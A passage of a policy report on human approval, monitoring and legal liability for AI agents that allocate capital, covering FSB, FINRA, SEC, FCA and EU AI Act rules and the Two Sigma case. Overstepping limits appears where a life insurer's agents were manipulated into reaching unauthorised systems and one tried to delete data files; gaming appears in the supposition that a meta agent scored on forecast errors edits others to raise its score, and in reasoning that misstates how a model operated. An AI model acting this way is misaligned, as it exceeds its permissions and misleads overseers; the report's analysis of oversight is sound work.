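A value threshold is easy to write and to audit, but it misses errors that repeat across many small transactions. Suppose a lender requires approval for any loan above 100,000. Its agent misreads the accounts of seasonal businesses and makes 500 loans of 20,000 to firms that can't repay them. The lender has committed 10 million on one mistaken assumption, and no one has approved any of the loans. A trigger that stopped the agent when its lending to one type of business doubled within a month would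 probably have brought the pattern to a person's attention. A trigger that required approval whenever the agent departed from the usual method might have done so too.

Risk-based triggers for human approval require some way to measure the risk. If the agent rates its own proposals, it partly controls whether anyone reviews them. An agent that underestimates the risk of a loan will probably also underestimate the need for approval. It seems safer to build triggers from quantities that separate software can calculate, such as the total lent to one industry this month, the share of missing data, or how far a proposed portfolio differs from the fund's current weights. A value threshold can still be one of several triggers.

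Approving transactions also does not limit what else an agent can do with its access. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in the final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Neither action would have triggered a rule about large payments. The draft deals with this risk separately, by telling firms to give each agent only the permissions its task requires and to watch for agents that query more databases than they need.

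### How to read a log full of approvals

Under the FSB draft, firms should check whether oversight works by looking for patterns in reviewers' decisions. They should investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, since these reviewers may be rubber-stamping them. They should also investigate overrides that suggest the agent is systematically pursuing the wrong goal.

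A long run of approvals is less suspicious when the agent makes few bad proposals. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of bad proposals and never rejects a good one. If 4% of proposals are bad, the reviewer rejects 2.4% of all proposals, and the chance of 100 approvals in a row is 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 9%. If only 0.5% are bad, the same reviewer has about a 74% chance of approving 100 in a row.

A supervisor can't tell from the log alone which situation a firm is in. The firm would need its own estimate of the agent's error rate, for instance from a careful second review of a random sample. Planted errors would also help.

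### Why "synthetic employees" disappeared

The FSB draft suggests that, as firms use more agents, they adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". This has some practical appeal because firms already know how to give new employees an identity, a job description and limited access, and how to withdraw that access when they leave. The draft separately recommends documented identifiers for agents.

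UK Finance, a trade body for banks and other financial firms, supported the draft's flexible approach but asked the FSB to present this comparison as an illustration, not an expected approach. The FSB removed the comparison altogether. According to CNA, the FSB instead tells firms in the final text to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

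An agent's record is weaker evidence about its future work than a human analyst's. A manager who has checked an analyst's first 50 valuations can reasonably check the next 50 less closely, because the analyst is still the same person, whereas an agent can change. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, merely shortening an answer form made an agent recommend a larger cash reserve on many more days. Good valuations from before such a change would be weak evidence that later ones are sound.

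Employees also pick up information that nobody formally gives them. A junior analyst at the pension fund might have heard over lunch about the employer's coming payment. A firm that thought of its AI agents as staff could easily forget that the agents can use only the information someone has given them access to.

### What the industry asked for

UK Finance also asked the FSB to make clear that the specific tools and frameworks in the draft, such as the named sources on cyber risks, were illustrations, just like synthetic employees. This is a reasonable request for a voluntary menu that boards are "strongly encouraged" to read. If inspectors start from the examples, a firm with a good but different process may have to explain why it lacks a tool the FSB named.

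The American Bankers Association called the draft a solid foundation and asked the FSB to reorganise and consolidate the practices so that banks of all sizes could apply them. It also offered case studies from community banks. The final report still has 12 practices. DIGIT reports that it remains a flexible framework rather than a binding standard, so the FSB kept the flexibility that UK Finance had supported.

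However, it strengthened its recommendations on agents, citing the feedback, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved. Firms therefore have more freedom in how they describe an agent, but they are more strongly expected to decide when it must stop and ask a human.

### Model risk management and models that change

In 2011, long before AI agents arrived, the US Federal Reserve issued guidance on controlling models that many banks came to follow. A bank lists its models and ranks them by how much harm an error could do. People who did not build a model then validate it by checking whether its theory and data make sense, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it in use. The guidance calls this "effective challenge". According to the guidance, it depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. These closely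 resemble the FSB's three conditions for oversight.

The method works well for models like credit scores. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of 10,000 similar borrowers will default within a year, and 6% do. If defaults were independent, chance would usually move the result by only about 0.2 percentage points. But defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the validators would first check whether the economy had worsened. They would still have a prediction, an outcome and a model they could run again.

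Validation works only if the model in use is the one the validators tested. If a supplier releases a new language model every 12 weeks and a bank's validators need eight weeks to test each one, a bank that adopts every release at once runs an unvalidated model two-thirds of the time. The bank can avoid this by keeping the old version until the tests are finished, but only while the supplier still offers it. New tools and edited prompts can change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

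An agent also gives validators much more to test than a credit-scoring model, which turns a set of inputs into one number. The agent chooses what to look up, which method to use and what to do with the result. If it has five options at each of eight steps, it can take 5⁸ = 390,625 routes, and a validator who tests 1,000 of them has covered about a quarter of 1%. Many routes will be trivial variations, so coverage may be better in practice. But the validator has to find out which routes matter, and that can change when someone adds a tool.

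This helps explain why participants in the Bank of England's roundtables doubted that traditional validation could last, and why several wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and outcome limits. The FSB's practice on performance also calls for testing and ongoing monitoring in proportion to the risk. Outcome limits apply however the agent reaches an outcome, but they cover only outcomes that someone thought to limit.

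A 2026 letter from the Federal Reserve leaves generative and agentic AI outside its guidance on model risk. Agents are still subject to supervision, because US banks must operate in a safe and sound manner whatever technology they use. A conventional credit score presumably stays within the guidance even when an agent consults it. The guidance on managing outside suppliers that the Federal Reserve and other US agencies issued in 2023 also matters, and the FSB draft treats it as technology-neutral. But the exclusion leaves banks without an agreed account of what it means to validate an agent. Until one exists, each bank has to devise its own, which its examiner may not accept.

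When people can't explain a system well, the draft suggests compensating controls, including human oversight and restricting the system to lower-risk work. It adds that such controls may often be only temporary. This caution matters for approval gates. A bank whose validators can't work out how an agent reaches its recommendations may respond by having a loan officer approve each one. The officer then has a few minutes to judge something that specialists failed to judge in weeks. An officer who knows something about the borrower can still add a great deal, but is unlikely to make up for the missing validation.

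### AI that oversees AI

If people can't follow everything agents do, firms will want software to help. The FSB draft accepts that monitoring may need to be continuous and that AI may have to do some of it. The draft calls one version of this "AI-in-the-loop", a phrase that *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* uses differently. The May 2026 toolkit from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, also covers AI that oversees AI.

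A monitor can save reviewers a lot of time, but it doesn't replace them. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a day, eight of them bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will raise about 17 alerts a day, seven of them justified. If a careful review takes half an hour, one person would need about eight and a half hours to get through them all.

If the agent improves until only one proposal in 200 is bad, the monitor will still raise about 11 alerts a day, but only about one in 12 will be justified. Reviewers may start to dismiss alerts by habit, just as they might rubber-stamp the agent's proposals without a monitor. The firm would also gain much less if the monitor ran on the same language model as the agent, because the two could make the same mistakes and the 90% figure would be too optimistic.

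According to the draft, firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the active monitoring. This establishes who is responsible for a failure but gives them no way to prevent one. Someone still has to test the monitor against known errors that come from a source other than the monitor.

### Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore

UK regulators rely heavily on existing rules, which can make named senior managers responsible for what an agent does. The FCA's Mills Review, on AI in retail finance, places uses of AI along a spectrum of autonomy, which fits the FSB's view that oversight should increase with autonomy. But the spectrum has no natural cutoff, so a firm still has to decide at what level of autonomy an agent must ask for approval.

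The FCA has also published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* (2026), which gives examples from its contact with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, where firms develop and test AI with the regulator's support. The examples show firms what the regulator likes and dislikes without creating a new rule. Those from the Lab may make the industry look better than it is, because a firm that volunteers to test its AI with its regulator is probably more careful than most. The examples from supervisory work should have less of this bias.

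Hong Kong comes closer to an explicit approval requirement for investment uses. In a November 2024 circular, its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) treated the use of language models to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. It expected firms, among other measures, to have a person review the output for factual accuracy before passing it on.

That is a narrower task than approving an investment decision. A reviewer could confirm every yield and price in a recommendation to move 5% of a fund into bonds and still pass it on without considering whether the move was wise. The circular's high-risk examples also concern what firms tell clients, so an agent that allocates a firm's own money, with no client reading its output, doesn't obviously fit them.

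The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed broader guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They cover agents and include human oversight among the controls that a firm should apply throughout a system's life, in proportion to its risk. Like the FSB, MAS largely leaves firms to determine which decisions need approval. This gives firms useful flexibility, but two banks could follow the same guidelines and disagree about whether the same loan needs human approval.

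### Evidence that an outsider could check

Approval also has to leave a record, or a supervisor can't tell whether it was real. The FSB draft suggests that firms document an agent's reasoning at each point where it decides by itself, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success.

MSP Advisory, a consultancy that responded to the draft, objected to treating the model's reasoning as proof. According to one of the draft's own annexes, it noted, a language model may describe one set of steps while operating differently. It wanted the FSB to class such reasoning as "unverified self-report", useful in an investigation but not enough to show how the system reached its output. This seems right, because DeepSeek-V3.2's written reasoning revealed little about its compliance with the rules in the live trading test by Zhao and colleagues.

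The consultancy proposed a stricter standard for records of what people did. Staff should make these records at the time, and the records should identify who did what and reveal any tampering. An independent examiner should be able to reconstruct the limits on the system, the challenges people raised and the risk they accepted, without help from anyone involved. Devin, who made a submission as an individual, asked for evidence about each decision where a firm relies materially on AI, and named credit and capital allocation among the areas that should qualify. Routine office use would face lighter requirements.

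For the pension fund, such a record would hold the proposal to move 50 million, the version of the IPS in force, the market data, the result of the limit checks, and each committee member's questions with the answers they received. An examiner who read it a year later could see that nobody had asked about money coming into the fund. If the record held only the agent's memo and a list of signatures, the examiner would learn that the committee had approved the move, but almost nothing about whether the members had considered it.

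Keeping this much for every small loan would be expensive, so Devin's proposal makes the burden depend on materiality. According to DIGIT, the FSB added material on documentation and transparency to its final report.

### Who approves, when and on what evidence

The table sets out what the main documents ask for. Only the Hong Kong circular attaches a human check to investment uses by name.

| Document | Who approves or checks | When | On what evidence |
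|---|---|---|---|
| FSB draft, June 2026 | One person, or two for dual authorisation | For example, above a set value, for high-risk actions, or outside the agent's scope | Outputs that staff are able to assess, with records of data, tools and reasoning |
| FSB final report, October 2026 | A person with responsibility that the firm has assigned | When a risk-based trigger applies | Documentation and records in proportion to the risk |
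| Federal Reserve model guidance, 2011 | Validators independent of the model's developers | Before use, and regularly afterwards | The model's theory, data and past results |
| SFC circular, 2024 | A person at the firm | Before high-risk output, such as investment advice, goes to its user | The factual accuracy of the output |

The validators in the third row assess a model, while the people in the other rows assess its output. A firm that lets an agent allocate money probably needs both kinds of assessment, because approving each trade won't reveal that the agent has a general bias toward expensive shares, and validating the agent won't reveal that today's trade is based on a wrong price.

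None of the four documents specifies how senior the approver must be. A firm could satisfy the FSB's text with a junior employee who has the training and the formal right to refuse. The word "incentive" in that text should make the firm cautious, though, because an employee may have strong reasons not to refuse a proposal that their own manager wants.

### Competence to challenge

Supervisors ask for people who can judge an agent's output, but say little about where the knowledge behind that output must come from. The FSB draft calls for staff who can assess what the AI produces, understand its capabilities and limits, and have training suited to the stage of the system's life they are responsible for. It doesn't require them to have written the methods. A firm could use a way of valuing bonds that an agent proposed, provided that someone competent could challenge the result.

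The draft recommends that firms assign the monitoring of a system after launch to staff who took no part in designing it, because they will be more objective. This weighs against the idea that the people who supply the knowledge should also control the agent. If a fund's only bond specialist wrote the agent's skill file, someone else would need to monitor how the agent used it. Large banks can manage this, but a small fund may have to choose between a monitor who is independent and one who understands bonds. The draft's allowance for size gives such a fund some freedom to compromise.

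A competent approver may also lack knowledge that is independent of the agent. An approver who learned about bond markets from the agent's memos could assess each new memo skillfully and still share any mistake repeated in all of them. A supervisor could test for this by asking the approver which assumption a recent decision depended on and what sources other than the agent's material they used to check it.

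## Legal duties and liability when an agent allocates capital

The supervisors' guidance rests on binding law. Most of that law predates AI agents, and it places duties on firms and people. Nobody can sue or fine an agent, so when its allocation goes wrong, a court or regulator asks which firm was responsible, which people ran that part of the firm, and what they did to prevent the loss.

### What a US investment adviser owes its clients

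In the United States, a firm that manages other people's investments for a fee is usually an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described in a 2019 interpretation as a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest. The adviser must have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong information. The adviser must also seek best execution when it chooses brokers, and monitor the portfolio to the extent the relationship calls for. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser from putting its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

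Neither duty requires a person to approve each trade, and online advisers have rebalanced portfolios automatically for years. But an adviser whose agent misreads the terms of a bond can't blame the agent, because the adviser had a duty to the client to investigate the bond. An agent can also create a conflict of interest that nobody intended. If developers reward it for raising the adviser's revenue, it may learn to prefer funds with high fees.

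In the pension fund example, an outside manager would probably not breach the duty of care just because its agent sold equities shortly before the employer's payment. Understanding an institutional client's objectives mostly means understanding its mandate, and nobody had told the manager about the payment. This conclusion would change if the trustees had told the manager's staff about the payment and the staff had failed to pass that information to the agent.

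The SEC can penalise an adviser for negligence without proving intent, but clients have weaker rights under the Investment Advisers Act. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can sue under the Act to cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid, but not for damages. A client who wants compensation therefore usually has to rely on the contract or on state law.

### Supervision by brokers and limits on their orders

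Brokers follow a separate rulebook, written by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees them. FINRA's annual oversight report of 9 December 2025 discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, applies existing rules to the technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business.

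Rule 3110 already requires a form of human review. A qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must review a brokerage firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. The firm may use risk to choose which transactions to review in detail, and the review can happen after the trade. A firm could therefore comply even if no person individually looks at most of the orders an agent executes.

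FINRA's list of risks from AI agents includes acting without human validation and approval, exceeding the authority the user intended, and lacking the domain knowledge for complex industry tasks. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive who co-leads its work on the technology, adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. He also reports that firms are beginning to explore agents that devise and execute trading strategies. FINRA's concern about agents' knowledge is close to Sury's concern about relying on a model's own views, but FINRA doesn't conclude that people must supply the knowledge. It suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict them.

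The law firm Baker Donelson puts this more strongly, advising that a firm whose agent can act without human approval must be able to explain what the agent decided and why. That is sensible preparation for an inspection, but FINRA only says that firms "may wish to consider" such matters, and Ruppert's article carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, is much more specific. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers send orders through them. Before an order reaches the market, automatic controls must reject it if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another order. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these financial checks, so neither a customer whose agent trades through the broker nor the agent itself can loosen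 them.

Such checks have to be automatic because a faulty system can send orders faster than any person can review them. In 2012, after a faulty software update, a system at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million and later paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

The rule hardly addresses whether an allocation is wise. The pension fund's order to sell 50 million of equities would pass if it was within the fund's credit limit and the prices were normal.

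### Two Sigma and the missing gate on model changes

The SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades with quantitative models, concerns an error that limits on trade orders could not catch. The case involved conventional forecasting models rather than a language-model agent. A human employee changed the models' settings, and the models then ran as the new settings specified.

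Two Sigma combined the forecasts of many models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. Some of the models' parameters were stored in a shared database that many employees could edit freely. According to the order, staff recognised by March 2019 that this weakness could hurt clients' returns. The firm did not fix it until August 2023.

Between November 2021 and August 2023, a researcher whom the order calls Modeler A changed settings without permission in more than a dozen models that were trading clients' money. The settings controlled how much a new model's forecasts had to differ from those of the firm's existing models. Weakening this requirement made his models more like ones that already worked, so they appeared more successful but contributed less that was new. The changes also led the firm to make trades it would not otherwise have made.

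Some client funds and accounts made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others made about $165 million less. An adviser owes its duty to each client, so gains for some clients did not excuse losses for others.

The $90 million was a civil penalty, of which two affiliated advisers, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, each paid $45 million. The firm also repaid $165 million to the harmed funds and accounts, for a total of $255 million. The penalty can't all be attributed to the missing control, because the settlement also covered a charge that the firm had made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings.

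In September 2025 prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma researcher, Jian Wu, with secretly manipulating investment models over the same period to inflate his pay by millions of dollars (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, 2025). According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the indictment alleges that when Two Sigma discovered the changes, Wu made more to hide what he had done. He faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. These are allegations, whereas the order against the firm is a settlement.

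A changed setting could reach a live model without anyone else's approval. A firm can enforce approval by removing researchers' permission to write to the live database and letting only reviewed changes through. This review has to cover numbers as well as code, because changing one number in a settings file may look trivial but still alter a portfolio.

The case is also relevant to the 44-agent pipeline, where a meta agent can make small edits to the other agents without a person's approval. Two Sigma's researcher allegedly had money at stake. An agent does not, but if developers score it on past forecast errors, it could also make edits that improve its score without improving the fund's investments. People at Two Sigma knew about the weakness for more than four years, so logging each edit would help only if someone read the log and acted on it.

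### Personal responsibility in Britain

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the FCA can act against a senior manager if three conditions hold:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

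The FCA has to prove the third condition, and a bad outcome alone doesn't prove it. A manager who tested an agent, limited its authority and acted on warnings has a defence even if the agent loses money. A manager who can't say what the agent was permitted to do is in a much weaker position.

The FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice include managers who seek expertise where they need it and human oversight that is more than a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also found firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them and had no clear way to challenge a decision when problems appeared. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to name both the person with day-to-day oversight of a model and the person ultimately accountable for its use. These can be different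 people, and the accountable person may never see an individual proposal.

The Consumer Duty adds an obligation to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. If tests show that an agent that divides savers' money among funds regularly puts people close to retirement into volatile shares, the harm is foreseeable, even if an employee approves each portfolio. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

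### When an agent's activity needs authorisation

Both regimes apply to firms that the FCA regulates. A technology company that offers an agent to the public may not think of itself as one. On 24 November 2026, the FCA warned such companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from regulation, which depends on what the agent does.

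The Paypers reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. A product may also need authorisation if its functions change after launch, and the FCA plans to keep assessing products as they develop.

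According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told members of Parliament in October that general information about how bonds work is outside regulation. If an agent recommends that a particular saver move 5% of her money into bonds, that is likely to be regulated advice. If the agent has discretion to move the money for her, its provider is probably managing investments, which is also a regulated activity. A company needs no authorisation to use an agent to divide its own budget, because it is not providing such a service to anyone.

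A conversation can easily drift from the first case to the second, and The Paypers notes that the FCA sees particular difficulty where a language model relies on personal context. A firm can stay clear of the boundary by withholding that context. Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain without access to users' bank balances, investments or mortgages, which the US version could see. Meta wants to connect it to UK banks only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026).

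The FCA confirmed that firms it already regulates, and their senior managers, remain responsible for an agent even if another company supplies it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that they must be able to show that they understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have", the risks, and the controls needed in normal and stressed conditions. This requirement will be uncomfortable for the many UK firms that told the Bank of England they rely on suppliers' assurances. The FCA's powers include fines, public censure, bans on individuals and prosecution.

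### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit legal rule on human oversight of AI. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

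The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. A lender could let the system decide routine cases and still comply, provided that trained staff can monitor it and step in.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not cover most allocation decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in finance, which include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness but not managing portfolios.

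| Decision | High-risk under Annex III? | Other binding EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a consumer for a loan | Yes | Data protection and consumer credit law give rights to human intervention |
| Scoring a company for a loan | Not listed | Banking rules on credit risk |
| Managing a client's portfolio | Not listed | The firm must ensure that its decisions suit the client, however automated they are |
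| Sending orders to a market | Not listed | Algorithmic trading rules |
| Dividing a company's budget | Not listed | National law on directors' duties |

The classification depends on what the developer intends the system for. If a bank uses a general office agent to score consumers, the bank can take on the developer's duties under the Act.

An amendment in 2026 delayed the high-risk obligations, which were due to start that August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, including consumer credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Some rights to human involvement start earlier. Under the EU's revised consumer credit law, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for a human review when a lender used automated processing to assess them.

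Agents that trade come under the algorithmic trading rules in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. These rules apply when a computer decides the details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The firm must check orders against limits on price, value and volume before sending them, monitor trading in real time, and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. A person designated by senior management must authorise the first deployment of an algorithm and every substantial update.

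That last requirement is a legal check on model changes, of the kind Two Sigma lacked. It leaves the firm to judge what is "substantial", so it has the same weakness as the materiality threshold in the 44-agent pipeline. It also does not cover an agent that recommends a new split between equities and bonds for traders to execute by hand, even though that decision may matter more to the fund than the timing of any order.

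### Whether a signature settles liability

Under each of the regimes above, the adviser, broker or lender remains responsible whether or not an employee approved the agent's proposal, although many firms seem to assume that liability passes to the approver. The employee's approval mainly adds the question of whether that employee also did something wrong.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a US company, grossly negligent because they had approved its sale without informing themselves. They had the authority to approve the sale, but they did so at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation, and had not read the merger agreement. Delaware has since let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a director who approves an agent's budget today without examining it would seldom pay personally.

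The law allows approvers to rely on people who know more than they do. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a US appeals court set three conditions for pension fiduciaries who rely on an expert. They must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make sure relying on the advice is reasonable in the circumstances. No court is known to have applied this test to an AI agent. If one did, trustees who knew about the employer's 50 million and never told the agent would have trouble meeting the second condition, even if they read its memo carefully.

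Data protection law comes closest to directly addressing the human who approves a decision in name only. People in the EU have a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The ruling makes it harder to argue that a later human step always turns an automated decision into a human one, although the case wasn't about a lender's employee who signs without looking. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more explicit, treating a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

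A loan officer in Britain who has to approve 200 proposals a day might sign one that a competent reviewer would have refused. The lender is responsible for the loan. The officer must follow a conduct rule that requires due skill, care and diligence, and could breach it by approving proposals without reading them. But if the officer had told the firm that the caseload was impossible, a senior manager who ignored the warning would probably be in more trouble than the officer. Records showing how little time the officer had would be evidence against the manager's claim to have taken reasonable steps.

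Han argues that an auditor who can't follow an agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision provides no meaningful oversight, and that approval then becomes "performative" and a liability for the institution. US lenders already have to give borrowers specific reasons for refusing them. An officer who signs an agent's refusal without understanding it can repeat the agent's stated reason but can't confirm that it was the real one.

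### Lawyers who think existing law is enough, and those who don't

Some regulators and lawyers hold that existing law already covers agents. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reads the FCA as starting from its current rules, under which firms can't outsource responsibility to algorithms or suppliers. Four UK regulators agree that agents fall within existing regimes, according to Financial Institutions News. Rathi told Parliament that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers. The argument is that duties such as reasonable care don't depend on the technology. The Two Sigma order didn't require a law about AI, and wouldn't have required one if an agent had changed the settings.

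But even supporters of the current framework think it needs more work. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI, while the FCA reviews the boundary of what it regulates. Rathi accepted that the boundary may eventually have to move for AI tools that come close to giving advice, and considered that a question for Parliament and society.

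Pinsent Masons finds a gap in payments law. A UK payment provider is generally liable for transactions the customer did not authorise. If a customer gives an agent a budget of £100 a month, she has not authorised any individual purchase, so it is unclear which purchases count as unauthorised and who bears the loss. The firm suggests that new rules might separate the customer's initial permission from later stages. The problem is smaller in investment law, because clients have long given managers discretion within a written mandate. The parties can therefore judge an agent's authority against a document such as the IPS.

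Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the AI Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the companies involved, and that agents fit none of these assumptions well. They also find its approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop and lost money over a month, repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. A person who could reverse any single sale might not have been alarmed by most of them.

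The EU's new product liability law covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a bad investment. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI. An investor who loses money because of an agent therefore has to rely mostly on the contract with the firm and on national law. Proving the claim may require records of the agent's decision that only the firm or its supplier holds.
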